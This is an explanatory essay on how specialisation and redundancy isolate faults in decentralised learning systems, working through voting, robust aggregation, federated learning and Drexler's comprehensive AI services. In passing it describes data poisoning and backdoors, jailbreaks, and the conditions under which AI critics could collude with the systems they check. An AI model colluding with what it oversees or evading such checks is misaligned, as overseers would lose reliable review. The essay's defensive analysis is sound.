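# Specialisation, redundancy and fault isolation in decentralised learning systems

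## What specialisation, redundancy and fault isolation mean in a system of learners

A decentralised learning system is a set of learners that together do what a single model might otherwise do. A learner is any unit that learns from data and acts partly on its own, such as a machine in a training run, a module inside a large network, a software agent or a robot. The word "decentralised" has no settled meaning. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019), an overview of the field, notes that some authors use it interchangeably with "distributed" and that others swap the two definitions. In the broad sense, it covers systems with or without a central server, as long as the learning happens in many places.

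In a system of learners, a specialist handles few of the system's tasks and a generalist handles most or all of them. A faulty specialist can affect little of the system's work, while generalists can replace one another and check one another's answers. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, argue for narrow systems but make a partial exception for decentralised ones. They point out that the parts of a decentralised system can all learn the same tasks, and the system can still isolate faults and confine corruption. If they are right, specialisation is only one way of isolating faults, and it has to be weighed against others by the resources it needs and the kinds of fault it stops.

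### Four learners, four tasks

Suppose four learners label photographs of birds, fish, trees and fungi. Each learner could train on a different kind of photograph, or every learner could train on all four kinds.

If the fungus specialist stops, the other three specialists carry on as before, but fungus photographs pile up until someone trains a replacement, because no other learner can label them. When one of the generalists stops, the remaining three go on labelling everything, with a third more work each.

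Suppose instead that the learner keeps running but gives wrong answers. With specialists, only the fungus labels are affected, but the error may go unnoticed for a long time because no other learner can identify fungi. With generalists, if the system sends each photograph to one learner at random, about a quarter of the labels in every category come from the faulty learner. If it sends each photograph to all four and takes the most common answer, the three good learners outvote the faulty one, but this takes four times as much computation.

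| | One task each | All four tasks, one learner per photograph | All four tasks, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner stops | One task stops | All tasks continue, with a quarter less capacity | All tasks continue, with three votes |
| One gives wrong answers | One task goes wrong | A quarter of the labels in every task are suspect | No task goes wrong if the other three are right |
| Two give the same wrong answers | Two tasks go wrong | Half the labels in every task are suspect | Votes tie in every task |
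| Three give the same wrong answers | Three tasks go wrong | Three quarters of the labels in every task are suspect | Every task goes wrong |

Voting protects every task until too many learners are faulty and then protects none, whereas a system of specialists loses one task for each faulty learner. A designer can also combine the two approaches. If each learner has two tasks and each task has two learners, the system survives any single stoppage. A wrong answer then shows up as a disagreement, but with only two answers the system cannot determine which is correct. Deciding by vote takes three learners per task. With twelve learners instead of four, a designer has many more such combinations to choose from.

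These arrangements differ in specialisation and redundancy. Specialisation is higher when each learner handles fewer of the system's tasks and the learners' tasks overlap less. Redundancy is the number of learners that can do the same task or, where learners hold knowledge but do not answer requests, how much of a lost learner's information the others hold. Both depend on what counts as one task, and there is no natural unit. El-Mhamdi and his co-authors give the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform, whose use could be described as "social media", "translation" or just predicting the next piece of text. They choose to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, and by that count a system can be general even if every learner in it is a specialist.

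### Kinds of fault and kinds of defence

A crash fault occurs when a learner stops working and the others can tell. A corrupted learner keeps working but sends wrong or hostile output. The technical literature calls such a learner "Byzantine", whether or not anyone intends harm. *Garfield* (2020), which describes a software library for training with unreliable machines, lists bugs, hardware defects, corrupted data and lost messages alongside attacks. Corrupted output can also look normal. An attacker may plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on chosen inputs, and leave the model's answers to other inputs intact.

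Engineers developed most of the remaining vocabulary long before anyone applied it to learning. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes a fault, which is the cause of an error, from the error itself, which is an incorrect part of a system's internal state, and from a failure, which is incorrect service to the user. Many errors never become failures, for instance because the system overwrites them in time. When a component fails, its bad output is a new fault for every component that receives it, and the sequence from fault to error to failure starts again there. Confinement means stopping this sequence before a fault's effects spread beyond the part of the system where it began.

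Outvoting means cancelling a corrupted learner's output by comparing it with the output of learners doing the same task. A majority vote is enough for labels, while numbers are usually combined by robust aggregation, a rule that limits the influence of a corrupted minority. Suppose three honest learners report 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a corrupted one reports 1,000. The plain average is 250.75. A trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, gives 1.05, and so does the median. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that no fixed weighted sum of the learners' reports, including the plain average, can tolerate even one corrupted learner.

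Robust rules work only when fewer than half of the learners are corrupted. Otherwise the corrupted group could pass for the honest one. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives this limit as n > 2f, where n is the number of learners and f is the number corrupted. Even within the limit, accuracy depends on data heterogeneity, which is how much the honest learners' data, and therefore their outputs, differ. If the honest reports had been −50, 1 and 70, a false report of 60 would not have stood out. Specialists tend to differ more than generalists, so specialisation can make outvoting less effective even where several learners formally share a task.

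A common-cause failure, in which several learners fail together because they share a flaw, also defeats outvoting. The flaw may come from the same base model or training data. If the four photograph labellers are copies of one model that mistakes a death cap for an edible mushroom, the vote is unanimous and wrong. According to Avizienis and his co-authors, identical copies protect adequately against hardware breakdowns, assuming that hardware components fail independently. Lasting design mistakes are present in every copy, so protecting against them requires separately designed versions. Researchers have to measure whether separately built AI models make different mistakes.

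### Machines, modules and teams

The largest body of theory concerns machines that train one model together. A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest, so each training step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Each machine computes these steps on its own share of the data, and the system combines the results.

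In federated learning the data never leave the machine. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, describe Google's use of it to train models for its mobile keyboard, among them next-word prediction, from text on people's phones. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, lay out one round of the standard procedure:

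1. A server picks some of the devices and sends them the current model, G.
2. Each device i takes several gradient steps on its own data and arrives at a changed model, Wᵢ.
3. The device sends back only its update, the difference Δᵢ = Wᵢ − G.
4. The server computes the new model, G + Σ wᵢΔᵢ, where the weight wᵢ is device i's share of the data in that round.

Crash faults are routine in this setting because phones often drop out mid-computation. Step 4 takes a weighted average of the updates, so a single corrupted update enters the model that every device receives in the next round. Some systems have no server, and machines exchange models directly with their neighbours.

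Expert modules inside a single network are learners in a looser sense, because they train jointly. In a mixture of experts, some layers of a language model contain many parallel modules, called experts, and only a few of them run for each token (a word or piece of a word). A router selects them. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the router as typically a single learned linear layer that scores every expert. The highest-scoring experts run, and the mixture-of-experts layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The open model Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128 experts per layer for each token, and GPT-OSS-20B runs 4 of 32.

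Experts are less specialised than their name suggests. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, found that experts in ordinary models specialise in surface features such as prepositions and punctuation, and that a single task ends up using most or all of them. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports some specialisation by subject. In one large model, the 64 experts that each layer used most for Wikipedia text and the 64 it used most for code overlapped by 16 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. The two findings are compatible because each subject used some experts more than others but still used the rest. In the same model, the busier half of the experts accounted for only 81 per cent of the routing on code and 89 per cent on Wikipedia text. Such preferences are too weak to justify assuming that a damaged expert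 harms only one subject.

The remaining kind of system is a team of software agents or robots. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) defines a language-model agent by its base model, the prompt that sets its role, and the tools it may use. A program passes messages among the agents and selects which one acts next. Robots in a swarm also have bodies and sensors, which the team loses when it loses a robot.

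These systems tend to have a part that every learner depends on, such as the server, the router or the program that passes the messages. Dividing the work among the learners does not confine a fault in that part. Yoon and colleagues changed a model's results on competition mathematics by retraining only the router in its last layer, which holds less than 0.001 per cent of the model's parameters.

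### Where the specialisation sits

A learner can be narrow in its data, its weights (the parameters it has learned), its role or its access rights, and is often narrow in some of these but not others. Phones in federated learning, for example, hold very different data but receive identical weights. An agent told to write code and another told to review it have different roles but may run on the same model. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* finds that in most current multi-agent systems, the agents have different roles but share a model. In its experiments, a single agent playing each role in turn matched the performance of such teams on benchmarks for coding, mathematics, question answering and planning. Five agents running on one model may therefore provide redundancy closer to that of one learner than that of five.

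Confinement depends mostly on access rights. El-Mhamdi and colleagues apply the security principle of least privilege, which gives each module only the access its task requires, so that a hacked or flawed module can do no more harm than its privileges allow. In their example, an AI model that only answers queries should have no access to the internet, the file system or the webcam. The principle doesn't require the model itself to be narrow, and a generalist with few permissions is better confined than a specialist with an administrator's password. However, a model with few permissions can still do harm through its output. If an email program sends a language model's replies without checking them, the model can spread a spam worm with no special access.

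### Three separate questions

Arguments about specialists and generalists often confuse three questions: how well the system works when nothing fails, how much it loses when a learner disappears, and how far a corrupted learner's influence reaches. Answering one helps little with the others. The single agent that matched whole teams did so with every part working, so that result doesn't show how either design would handle a faulty member. *Robustness of Decentralised Learning to Nodes and Data Disruption* (2024) addresses the second question and reports that training held up after well-connected machines were removed, as long as the remaining machines had enough representative data. A rule that copes with any number of departures may still fail, as plain averaging does, when a single machine stays in the network and sends false information.

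The evidence comes in several forms with different weaknesses. A theorem about corrupted learners covers every possible misbehaviour, including attacks nobody has thought of, but only when its assumptions hold. Avizienis and colleagues describe two ways such assumptions can fail in practice. A component may break in a way the designers did not foresee, or breakdowns they assumed were independent may share a cause. They add that assuming the worst can make the whole system less dependable, because it requires extra redundancy and machinery.

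An experiment tests one attack on one system, so it can understate the danger, since a more effective attack may exist. It can also overstate the danger. Chen and colleagues object that many published experiments guarantee the attacker a fixed share of the devices in every round, whereas real servers choose devices at random. They calculate that if a server picks 10 of 100 devices each round, an attacker must control roughly 70 of the 100 to have a 99 per cent chance of controlling at least four of the ten. Under more realistic conditions, several well-known attacks became erratic or much less effective. They also examined 14 federated learning platforms and found robust aggregation in only three, so results about robust aggregation rules describe what systems could do more than what most of them do.

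Simulations of agents and robots can show that a mechanism is possible under tasks and costs chosen by the researchers. Measurements of deployed models show how often they err together, but not how a team of them would handle those errors. Insect colonies have kept working despite losing workers for millions of years, but the analogy between ants and trained models has to be justified separately.

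## What arguments and simple models predict

With four learners, the choice was mostly between giving each learner one task and giving each learner all four. Twelve learners allow intermediate designs, and some arithmetic shows how faults affect them.

### Twelve learners in a ring

Suppose twelve learners and twelve tasks form a ring, and each learner handles k neighbouring tasks, so that every task has k learners. At k = 3, learner 1 handles tasks 1, 2 and 3, learner 2 handles tasks 2, 3 and 4, and so on to learner 12, which handles tasks 12, 1 and 2. At k = 1 the learners are pure specialists with no substitutes, and at k = 12 they are all generalists. Suppose also that each learner fails with probability 0.05, independently of the others.

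If the failures are crashes, the system loses a task only when all of the k learners assigned to it crash. This happens with probability 0.05ᵏ, so the expected number of lost tasks is 12 × 0.05ᵏ, which is 0.6 for k = 1, 0.03 for k = 2 and 0.0015 for k = 3. Each extra learner per task divides the expected number of lost tasks by 20.

If the failures are corruptions, extra learners help less. A corrupted learner affects k of the 12 tasks. As with the photograph labellers, its answer is accepted at k = 1 and disputed by one honest learner at k = 2. At k = 3 the two honest learners outvote it if their answers are similar enough. A task at k = 3 is lost when at least two of its three learners are corrupted, and the expected number of such tasks is 12 × (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³), or about 0.09. Moving from one learner per task to three therefore cuts expected losses 400-fold for crashes but only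 about sevenfold for corruption.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected tasks lost to crashes | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.0015 | Practically 0 |
| Tasks that one corrupted learner reaches | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Fate of its answers | They stand | Contested | Outvoted | Outvoted |
| Tasks that seven corrupted learners control | 7 | 2 to 6, with others contested | 6 to 9 | 12 |

The threshold seen with four generalists also appears at k = 12, where five corrupted learners change no outcomes, six tie every vote, and seven decide every task.

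Between the extremes, the damage depends on which learners are corrupted. Neighbours at k = 3 share two tasks, so an attacker who corrupts learners 1 and 2 controls tasks 2 and 3. This is one task per corrupted learner, the same as with pure specialists. An attacker who corrupts learners 1, 2, 4 and 5 controls five tasks, one more than with pure specialists. Assigning three learners to each task therefore protects well against random faults, but much less well against an attacker who can choose targets.

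### When learners fail together

The benefit of copies depends heavily on learners failing independently. Suppose each learner's total failure probability is still 0.05, but one fifth of it comes from a shared flaw that disables all twelve learners at once. The shared flaw then occurs with probability 0.01, and each learner otherwise fails on its own with probability of about 0.04. With k learners per task, the expected number of lost tasks is 12 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04ᵏ), which is 0.6 for k = 1, 0.14 for k = 2 and 0.12 for k = 3. Adding more learners per task cannot bring it below 0.12. If every failure came from the shared flaw, the expected loss would be 0.6 for every k.

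A shared flaw also makes specialists more likely to fail together. At k = 1 the average loss is 0.6 with or without the flaw, but with it the system loses all twelve tasks together one time in a hundred, which would almost never happen with independent specialists. A shared flaw therefore stops generalists from outvoting faults and specialists from confining them.

The ring also assumes that a learner with many tasks fails as often as a learner with one. If breadth makes learners more fragile, redundancy helps less, but only a large difference would cancel its benefit. Two-task learners that crashed with probability 0.2, four times the original rate, would still lose only 0.48 tasks on average, compared with 0.6 for pure specialists. Majority voting tolerates a smaller increase in failures. With three learners per task, it stops helping once the probability of corruption passes about 0.135.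 Much of the argument between specialisation and generality is about whether broad learners are more fragile than narrow ones, or more accurate.

### The case for specialisation

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that they are more fragile, and add reasons from engineering, economics and sociology. They first set aside complaints about narrow work, such as boredom and loss of purpose, because these apply to human workers, not algorithms.

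Their machine-learning argument is that large, general models are easier to attack. In data poisoning, an attacker slips false examples into the training data, and the main defences amount to removing outliers. The more parameters a model has, the more widely honest examples scatter, and the more room a poisoner has to bias training without standing out. In a model with a million parameters, if honest updates vary by about one unit in each parameter, they typically lie about 1,000 units from their average. A false update could lie just as far away, in a direction the attacker chooses, and look no more unusual. Larger models also make privacy harder to protect, because the leading method of hiding individuals' data adds noise to every parameter. Longer inputs give users more room for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

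These points concern the size of a model more than the breadth of its work. The paper notes that a system offering one narrow service may contain trillions of parameters. Its point about data heterogeneity is directly about breadth. A general model needs many kinds of data, usually collected from across the web and partly from dubious sources, and malicious examples are harder to find in such a mixture. It can't reject data for being off topic, as a model trained only on fungi can reject a photograph of a fish.

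The engineering argument concerns modules, which are parts with a precisely defined job. Engineers can test a module, and sometimes prove it correct, without examining the rest of the system. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of SHA-256, a function that computes a short fingerprint of a file. Because it does only this, researchers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and most modern software relies on it. A narrow job also makes it clear which permissions a module needs, so it is easier to grant only those, a principle called least privilege. El-Mhamdi and colleagues contrast modules with tightly integrated services. They argue that when intruders broke into Microsoft's online email service in 2023, the breach may have endangered customers who used only some of the company's cloud services, because those services are so closely connected.

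Modules can also be redundant. If several organisations each design an interchangeable version of the same module, the system can switch between them. One example is the AT Protocol, a set of rules that divides a social network into separate jobs, such as storing data, collecting posts, labelling them and choosing what to show. Different groups can run competing versions of each.

In the ring, learners gain substitutes only by becoming broader. A designer could instead replace the twelve three-task learners with 36 one-task learners, three for each task. Expected crash losses would stay at 0.0015, and two honest learners would still outvote a corrupted one. But each corrupted learner would affect one task instead of three, and seven corrupted learners could control at most three tasks instead of six to nine. Specialisation and redundancy therefore conflict only when the number of learners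 is fixed, or when three narrow learners need many more resources than one broad one.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues apply an economic argument from Adam Smith and David Ricardo to organisations and algorithms. Smith described a pin factory that divided the work into eighteen operations, and observed that each division raised output, up to a limit set by the size of the market. Under Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, a weaker producer can help a stronger one by concentrating on what it does best, even if the stronger producer is better at that too.

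Both theories concern output when everything works, but dividing labour can also make production more vulnerable to absences. If eighteen workers in the pin factory each perform one operation and each is absent 5 per cent of the time, all eighteen are present only 40 per cent of the time. Without stand-ins, one absence stops the line. The same applies to the ring if its tasks depend on one another. All twelve tasks are running 54 per cent of the time at k = 1 and 97 per cent at k = 2. Specialisation confines a crash only when the other tasks can continue without the missing one.

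The sociological argument starts from Émile Durkheim, who held that the division of labour binds industrial societies together because specialists depend on one another. Durkheim wanted professional bodies to settle conflicts and act as moral authorities. In this argument, the bodies that set web and internet standards, such as the World Wide Web Consortium, are a parallel. Another part of the argument is that company towns, where one firm was employer, landlord, shopkeeper and school authority, may have failed partly because one organisation tried to do everything. Company towns are weak evidence about learning systems, since they may have declined for many other reasons. Standards bodies matter more for fault tolerance, because a replacement module works only if it accepts the same inputs and produces the same kind of output as the old one.

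The paper also acknowledges limits to specialisation. A tool that fits one setting too closely may stop working when the setting changes, and a person or a higher-level algorithm has to decide what each part specialises in. That allocator is another shared part whose mistakes affect everyone. The paper also concedes that a system may be better off general if the goal is autonomy and resilience, though it may be unwise for others to depend on it. The argument concerns the services a system offers to outsiders, so it leaves open how a decentralised system should divide its work internally.

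### The statistical case for generality

Statistics gives a reason to expect broad learners to be more accurate. In the 1950s, the statistician Charles Stein proved that for three or more quantities, a method that estimates them using all the data together has a lower expected total error than one that estimates each from its own data. This result, known as Stein's paradox, holds even if the quantities are unrelated.

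Suppose there are m tasks. Each has an unknown true value θᵢ and one noisy measurement Xᵢ, and the noise has variance 1. A specialist would report Xᵢ, with an expected squared error of 1, so m specialists have a total expected error of m. The James–Stein rule, as Efron and Morris (1975) present it in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, starts with any initial guess μᵢ for each task and moves each measurement towards its guess:

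θ̂ᵢ = μᵢ + (1 − (m − 2)/S)(Xᵢ − μᵢ), where S = Σⱼ(Xⱼ − μⱼ)²

S measures how far the measurements, taken together, are from the guesses. If S is close to m, noise alone could explain the distance, and the rule moves the measurements most of the way to the guesses. If S is much larger than m, most of the distance must be real, and the rule hardly moves them.

If ten tasks all have true values of zero and the guesses are also zero, S is 10 on average. When S is exactly 10, the rule multiplies every measurement by 1 − 8/10 = 0.2. Averaged over all possible measurements, the total error falls from 10 to 2.

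This is the most favourable case, because every guess is right. In general, the total error is at most m − (m − 2)²/(m − 2 + D), where D is the sum of the squared distances between the true values and the guesses. With ten tasks, the bound is 2 when D is 0, about 6.4 when D is 10 and about 9.9 when D is 1,000. It always stays below 10, but pooling gains little when the guesses are poor. Many versions of the rule use the average of all the measurements as the guess. These versions gain little when the true values lie far apart, as Vassend, Sober and Fitelson explain in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*. Pooling therefore helps most when tasks are similar.

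Only the total expected error across tasks is guaranteed to fall, and individual tasks can get worse. According to Efron and Morris, with m tasks the expected error on a single task can be up to m/4 times that of a separate estimate, or 2.5 times with ten tasks. They tested the rule on 18 baseball players, using each player's first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict his batting average for the rest of it. The rule moved each player's estimate about 79 per cent of the way to the group average. Total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the predictions improved for 15 players and got worse for three.

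One of the three was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris included because he was an unusually good hitter. He began the season at .400, the rule lowered his estimate to .290, and he batted .346 for the rest of the season. Efron and Morris also tried limiting how far the rule could move any one player's estimate. With one such limit, Clemente's estimate became .351. The limit kept 80 per cent of the expected reduction in total error and lowered the highest possible expected error for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52, where a separate estimate has an error of 1. A learning system with one unusual task can likewise pool fully for the best total, or give up part of the gain to protect that task.

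Vassend and colleagues describe a stranger consequence of minimising only the total error. Suppose we add the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the baseball problem, and a sample shows 40 per cent foreign and 60 per cent domestic. If we count foreign cars, the average over the players and the cars is about 27 per cent, so the rule lowers the estimated foreign share towards 27 per cent. If we count domestic cars instead, the rule lowers the estimated domestic share. Both methods reduce the expected total error but give contradictory answers about Chicago, so a low total error is a poor reason to trust the pooled answer on any particular task.

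The gain also does not require learners that perform every task. In the formula with fixed guesses, each of ten specialists needs only one number from the others, S. If a corrupted learner reported an extremely large measurement, S would become very large, the multiplier would approach 1, and each honest learner would keep its own measurement. The system would lose the benefit of pooling, but the false value would not pull the honest estimates towards it. A model that trains directly on everyone's raw data lacks this built-in protection.

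El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept the mathematics but make two replies. First, Stein's result is about information and leaves out computation. A general estimator may need far more computation than several narrow ones, and the authors point out that scientists, too, have organised themselves into specialised communities. Second, the theorem assumes safe data. Pooling makes it easier to combine records in ways that identify people, and it lets a poisoner affect every task through one dataset. Recommendation systems work much better when they learn from similar users, which is the kind of gain Stein's result predicts, but this has also given fake accounts enormous influence over what billions of people see.

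The reply about poisoning holds up better than the reply about computing, which depends on how often the system reuses what it has learned. If twelve separate models each take 10 units of computing to train, the total is 120. If one general model takes 50 units to train and 1 more to adapt to each of the twelve tasks, the total is 62. The general model then needs less computing overall, even though training it takes five times as much as training any one specialist.

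### General ability from many narrow services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that developers build many AI services, each with a bounded task, instead of one agent that can do everything and keeps improving itself. He calls this comprehensive AI services. Some services would coordinate others, and some would develop new ones. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers, for example, combines separate components for vision, planning, speech recognition and interpreting what people say. The whole collection of services would be generally intelligent by the usual definition, although no single service would need to be.

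Drexler's specialists have narrow tasks but not necessarily narrow knowledge. A translation service may need to know about history, chemistry and sport, though it only translates text. Drexler also expects the boundaries between specialists to be soft. A module that translates chemistry textbooks benefits from mathematical texts, and one that covers the history of chemistry benefits from both chemistry and history. Developers would draw these boundaries for efficiency, not to restrict what any part can do. This overlap gives a system some of the redundancy of the ring at k = 2 or 3, but it also makes a service's label a poor guide to what the service could do if it were corrupted.

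The proposal treats the loss of a specialist partly as a repair problem. Drexler pictures each service as a tile covering part of a space of possible tasks. When a task falls into a gap between tiles, a development service builds or adapts a specialist to fill it, which takes data, computation and time. Fast repair can replace some redundancy. If each learner in the ring is down 5 per cent of the time, and developers halve the repair time, the average number of missing tasks falls from 0.6 to about 0.3 at k = 1, and from 0.03 to about 0.0075 at k = 2. However, every specialist then depends on the development service, which could build the same fault into every replacement if it were corrupted.

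Drexler relies on independent checks to guard against corrupted services. Several systems propose answers and several critics examine them. Any one critic can expose a bad answer, so the method needs only one honest and competent critic, not a majority. If each critic catches half of all bad answers, five independent critics together miss about 3 per cent, but five with identical blind spots still miss half. However, if any critic can block an answer, one corrupted critic can block every answer.

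Critics might also collude with the systems they are supposed to check. Drexler argues that designers can prevent this, and lists conditions that make collusion easier: few participants, similar histories and objectives, repeated decisions that everyone can observe, and a scheme that still works if some participants refuse to join. Designers can counter these conditions by using many different systems, giving each only the information its task requires, and running fixed copies that keep no memory from one problem to the next. With these measures in place, he argues, adding more untrustworthy components can make the whole system safer.

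Drexler acknowledges that services that are safe on their own may behave in unintended ways when connected, and might even begin to act like a single agent with goals that nobody chose. Testing each component would not necessarily reveal this. He also reports the criticism that developing so many separate systems may be expensive. The industry later avoided much of that expense by sharing models.

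### Specialists with a common base

Developers now commonly adapt a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, to particular tasks. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 post and discussion on the forum LessWrong, treats this as the main development that Drexler's report missed. One participant argued that the field could have become modular but had instead produced three big laboratories with three big foundation models. The participant added that the running copies of ChatGPT were identical and had the same values and memories. The author agreed that this counted significantly against Drexler's picture, but replied that pressure to specialise could still produce a modular system, just as versatile human workers divide their labour.

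The objection about fault tolerance is that a flaw in the base can pass to every specialist built on it. The specialists have separate tasks and perhaps separate permissions, but in the ring they would resemble the learners with a common flaw, which have a 1 in 100 chance of losing all twelve tasks together and which extra copies barely help. Drexler's own reasoning supports the objection. Specialists with a common base are similar, and he lists similarity among the conditions that make collusion easier and treats diversity as essential to independent checking.

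Some faults do not come from the base, though. A participant in the same discussion had noticed that GPT-4 could recognise its own rule-breaking output if a separate session examined the text without the jailbreak prompt that had produced it. This is an anecdote about one model, but it fits the arithmetic, because the second copy had not seen the prompt that corrupted the first. Identical copies can catch faults caused by what one of them has read, but they are much less use against faults they all learned in training.

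The same participant proposed that the checker come from a different lineage, with Google's PaLM 2 checking OpenAI's GPT-4 and vice versa. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a forum guide to Drexler's work, points to coordinated small models that outcompete large ones on narrow tasks, which are another possible source of variety.

How much a few lineages help depends on where the designer puts them. Suppose the twelve learners run on three foundation models, A, B and C, with four learners on each, and each learner handles three tasks. If the designer places the four A learners side by side, a flaw in A gives the flawed learners a majority on four tasks. If the models alternate A, B, C round the ring, every task has one learner on each model. A flaw in A then corrupts one vote in three on every task, and the other two outvote it. The alternating design works only if the models have different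 flaws. If A and B share a flaw, the flawed learners win the vote on all twelve tasks, compared with eight when learners on the same model sit together.

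## Theorems on corrupted learners that train one shared model

In the ring of twelve, two honest learners could outvote a corrupted one only if their answers were similar enough. When learners train a shared model, their answers are updates to its parameters, and honest updates differ whenever the learners' data differ. As Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) explain in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, the server cannot tell whether an unusual update comes from a corrupted learner or from an honest one with rare data. It should ignore the update in the first case, but would lose valuable information by doing so in the second.

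Suppose, for example, that three learners each hold a private number, at most one of them is corrupted, and the server wants the average of the honest numbers. The reports are 0, 5 and 10. If the third learner is corrupted, the right answer is 2.5, and if the first is corrupted, it is 7.5. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so any answer is wrong by at least 2.5 in at least one of them. More computation would not reduce this error. To do better, the server would need to know something in advance about how the honest numbers are related.

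### When exact recovery is possible

Suppose each learner i has a cost function Qᵢ(x), which measures how badly a model x fits that learner's data. Without faults, the system looks for the x with the lowest total cost over all learners. A corrupted learner can hide its real data, so the goal becomes finding the x with the lowest total cost over the honest learners only.

In *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, Gupta and Vaidya (2020) proved a result for smooth, bowl-shaped cost functions. With up to f corrupted learners among n, a method can always find the exact answer if and only if the learners have 2f-redundancy, which means that every group of at least n − 2f honest learners has the same best solutions as all the honest learners together.

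The 2f arises because f corrupted learners can join n − 2f honest ones to form a group of n − f. This group is as large as the smallest possible honest group and looks just as credible, so its n − 2f honest members must be enough to determine the answer.

Learners averaging private numbers meet this condition only if all the honest learners hold the same number. If learner i holds xᵢ and its cost is (x − xᵢ)², a group's total cost is lowest at the average of its members' numbers. Swapping one member for a learner with a different number would change that average, which the condition does not allow.

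Learners can also hold different data and still meet the condition. In an example from Gupta, Doan and Vaidya (2020), in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy*, five honest learners each hold one noise-free equation in two unknowns:

- x = 1
- 0.8x + 0.5y = 1.3
- 0.5x + 0.8y = 1.3
- 0.3x + y = 1.3
- x + 0.3y = 1.3

A sixth learner is corrupted, so n = 6 and f = 1. Each equation describes a line, and no learner can find both unknowns from its own line. But any two of the five honest lines cross only at (1, 1), so any four honest learners determine the answer. The corrupted learner can report any line, but at least five of the six lines still pass through (1, 1). Any other point lies on at most one honest line, so at most two of the six lines pass through it.

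The learners in this test had no server. Each one repeatedly compared its estimate with those of the other five, discarded the estimate furthest from its own, moved towards the rest, and then returned to the nearest point on its own line. They reached (1, 1) even though the corrupted learner kept sending random numbers between 0 and 10, but they did not reach it without the discarding step. The theorem covers at most about 15 per cent corrupted learners and this test had 17 per cent, so the method did better here than its theorem guarantees, although random numbers are a mild attack.

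Exact recovery therefore depends on how much the learners' information overlaps, and their data need not be the same. Suppose a system has to find ten unknowns and tolerate one corrupted learner. If each learner specialises in measuring one unknown, the system needs three learners per unknown, or 30 in total. If each learner instead reports a different mixture of all ten unknowns, 12 learners are enough, because any ten of their reports determine all the unknowns.

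The 12 learners are more exposed to a second fault, though. Two corrupted learners can agree on a false point that satisfies nine of the ten honest equations. That point satisfies 11 equations in total, while the true point satisfies only 10. The false point can be wrong in all ten unknowns, whereas two corrupted specialists could falsify at most one. Spreading information across learners therefore has the same all-or-nothing threshold as majority voting among generalists.

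Designers can also create redundancy deliberately. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (Liu, 2021) describes Draco, a method in which the server gives the same data to r learners and can then correct up to (r − 1)/2 corrupted ones, so tolerating two corrupted learners takes five copies of every computation. A later scheme reduces computation by checking for faults only in randomly chosen rounds and removing any faulty learner it finds. Both schemes need a server that can distribute the data, so they do not suit federated learning, where the data stay on people's phones.

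Without redundancy, only weaker guarantees are possible. Gupta and Vaidya show that, if costs are never negative, a server can find a model whose total cost over all but at most f of the honest learners is no higher than the lowest total cost possible over all of them. Liu reports a similar result for models with a single parameter. The server can minimise a weighted sum of the honest learners' costs, but up to f of those learners may have almost no weight. The neglected learners may well be the ones with rare data.

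### When learners almost agree

Noise in the data is usually enough to break exact redundancy. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, therefore define an approximate version. Learners have (2f, ε)-redundancy if removing up to f members from any group of n − f moves the group's best solution by at most ε. Without this property, no deterministic method can guarantee an answer within ε of the right one. With it, a server can guarantee an answer within 2ε, using the following method:

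1. Every learner sends its whole cost function to the server.
2. For every group of n − f learners, the server computes the best solution and measures how far it can move when f members drop out.
3. The server chooses the group whose solution moves least and outputs that solution.

The chosen group shares at least n − 2f honest members with any group of n − f honest learners. Its solution is within ε of the best solution for those shared members, which is within ε of the right answer, so the total error is at most 2ε.

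With 100 learners and f = 10, the server would have to check about 17 trillion groups, so the method mainly shows what is possible. A practical alternative discards the f longest gradients at each step and adds up the rest. For the same 100 learners, its guarantee is no better than about 57ε in the most favourable case.

### How disagreement lowers the limit

The (2f, ε) condition concerns where the learners' best solutions lie. During training, however, the server sees gradients, and these can differ in other ways. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, measure the disagreement with two numbers, G and B. Let Lᵢ be the loss of honest learner i, L the average loss of the honest learners, and ∇ the gradient. The learners satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity if, for every possible model θ,

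average over honest i of ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇L(θ)‖².

The left side is the average squared distance between the honest gradients and their average. At the best shared model the average gradient is zero, so G² limits the disagreement there. B² limits how fast the disagreement grows as the average gradient gets larger.

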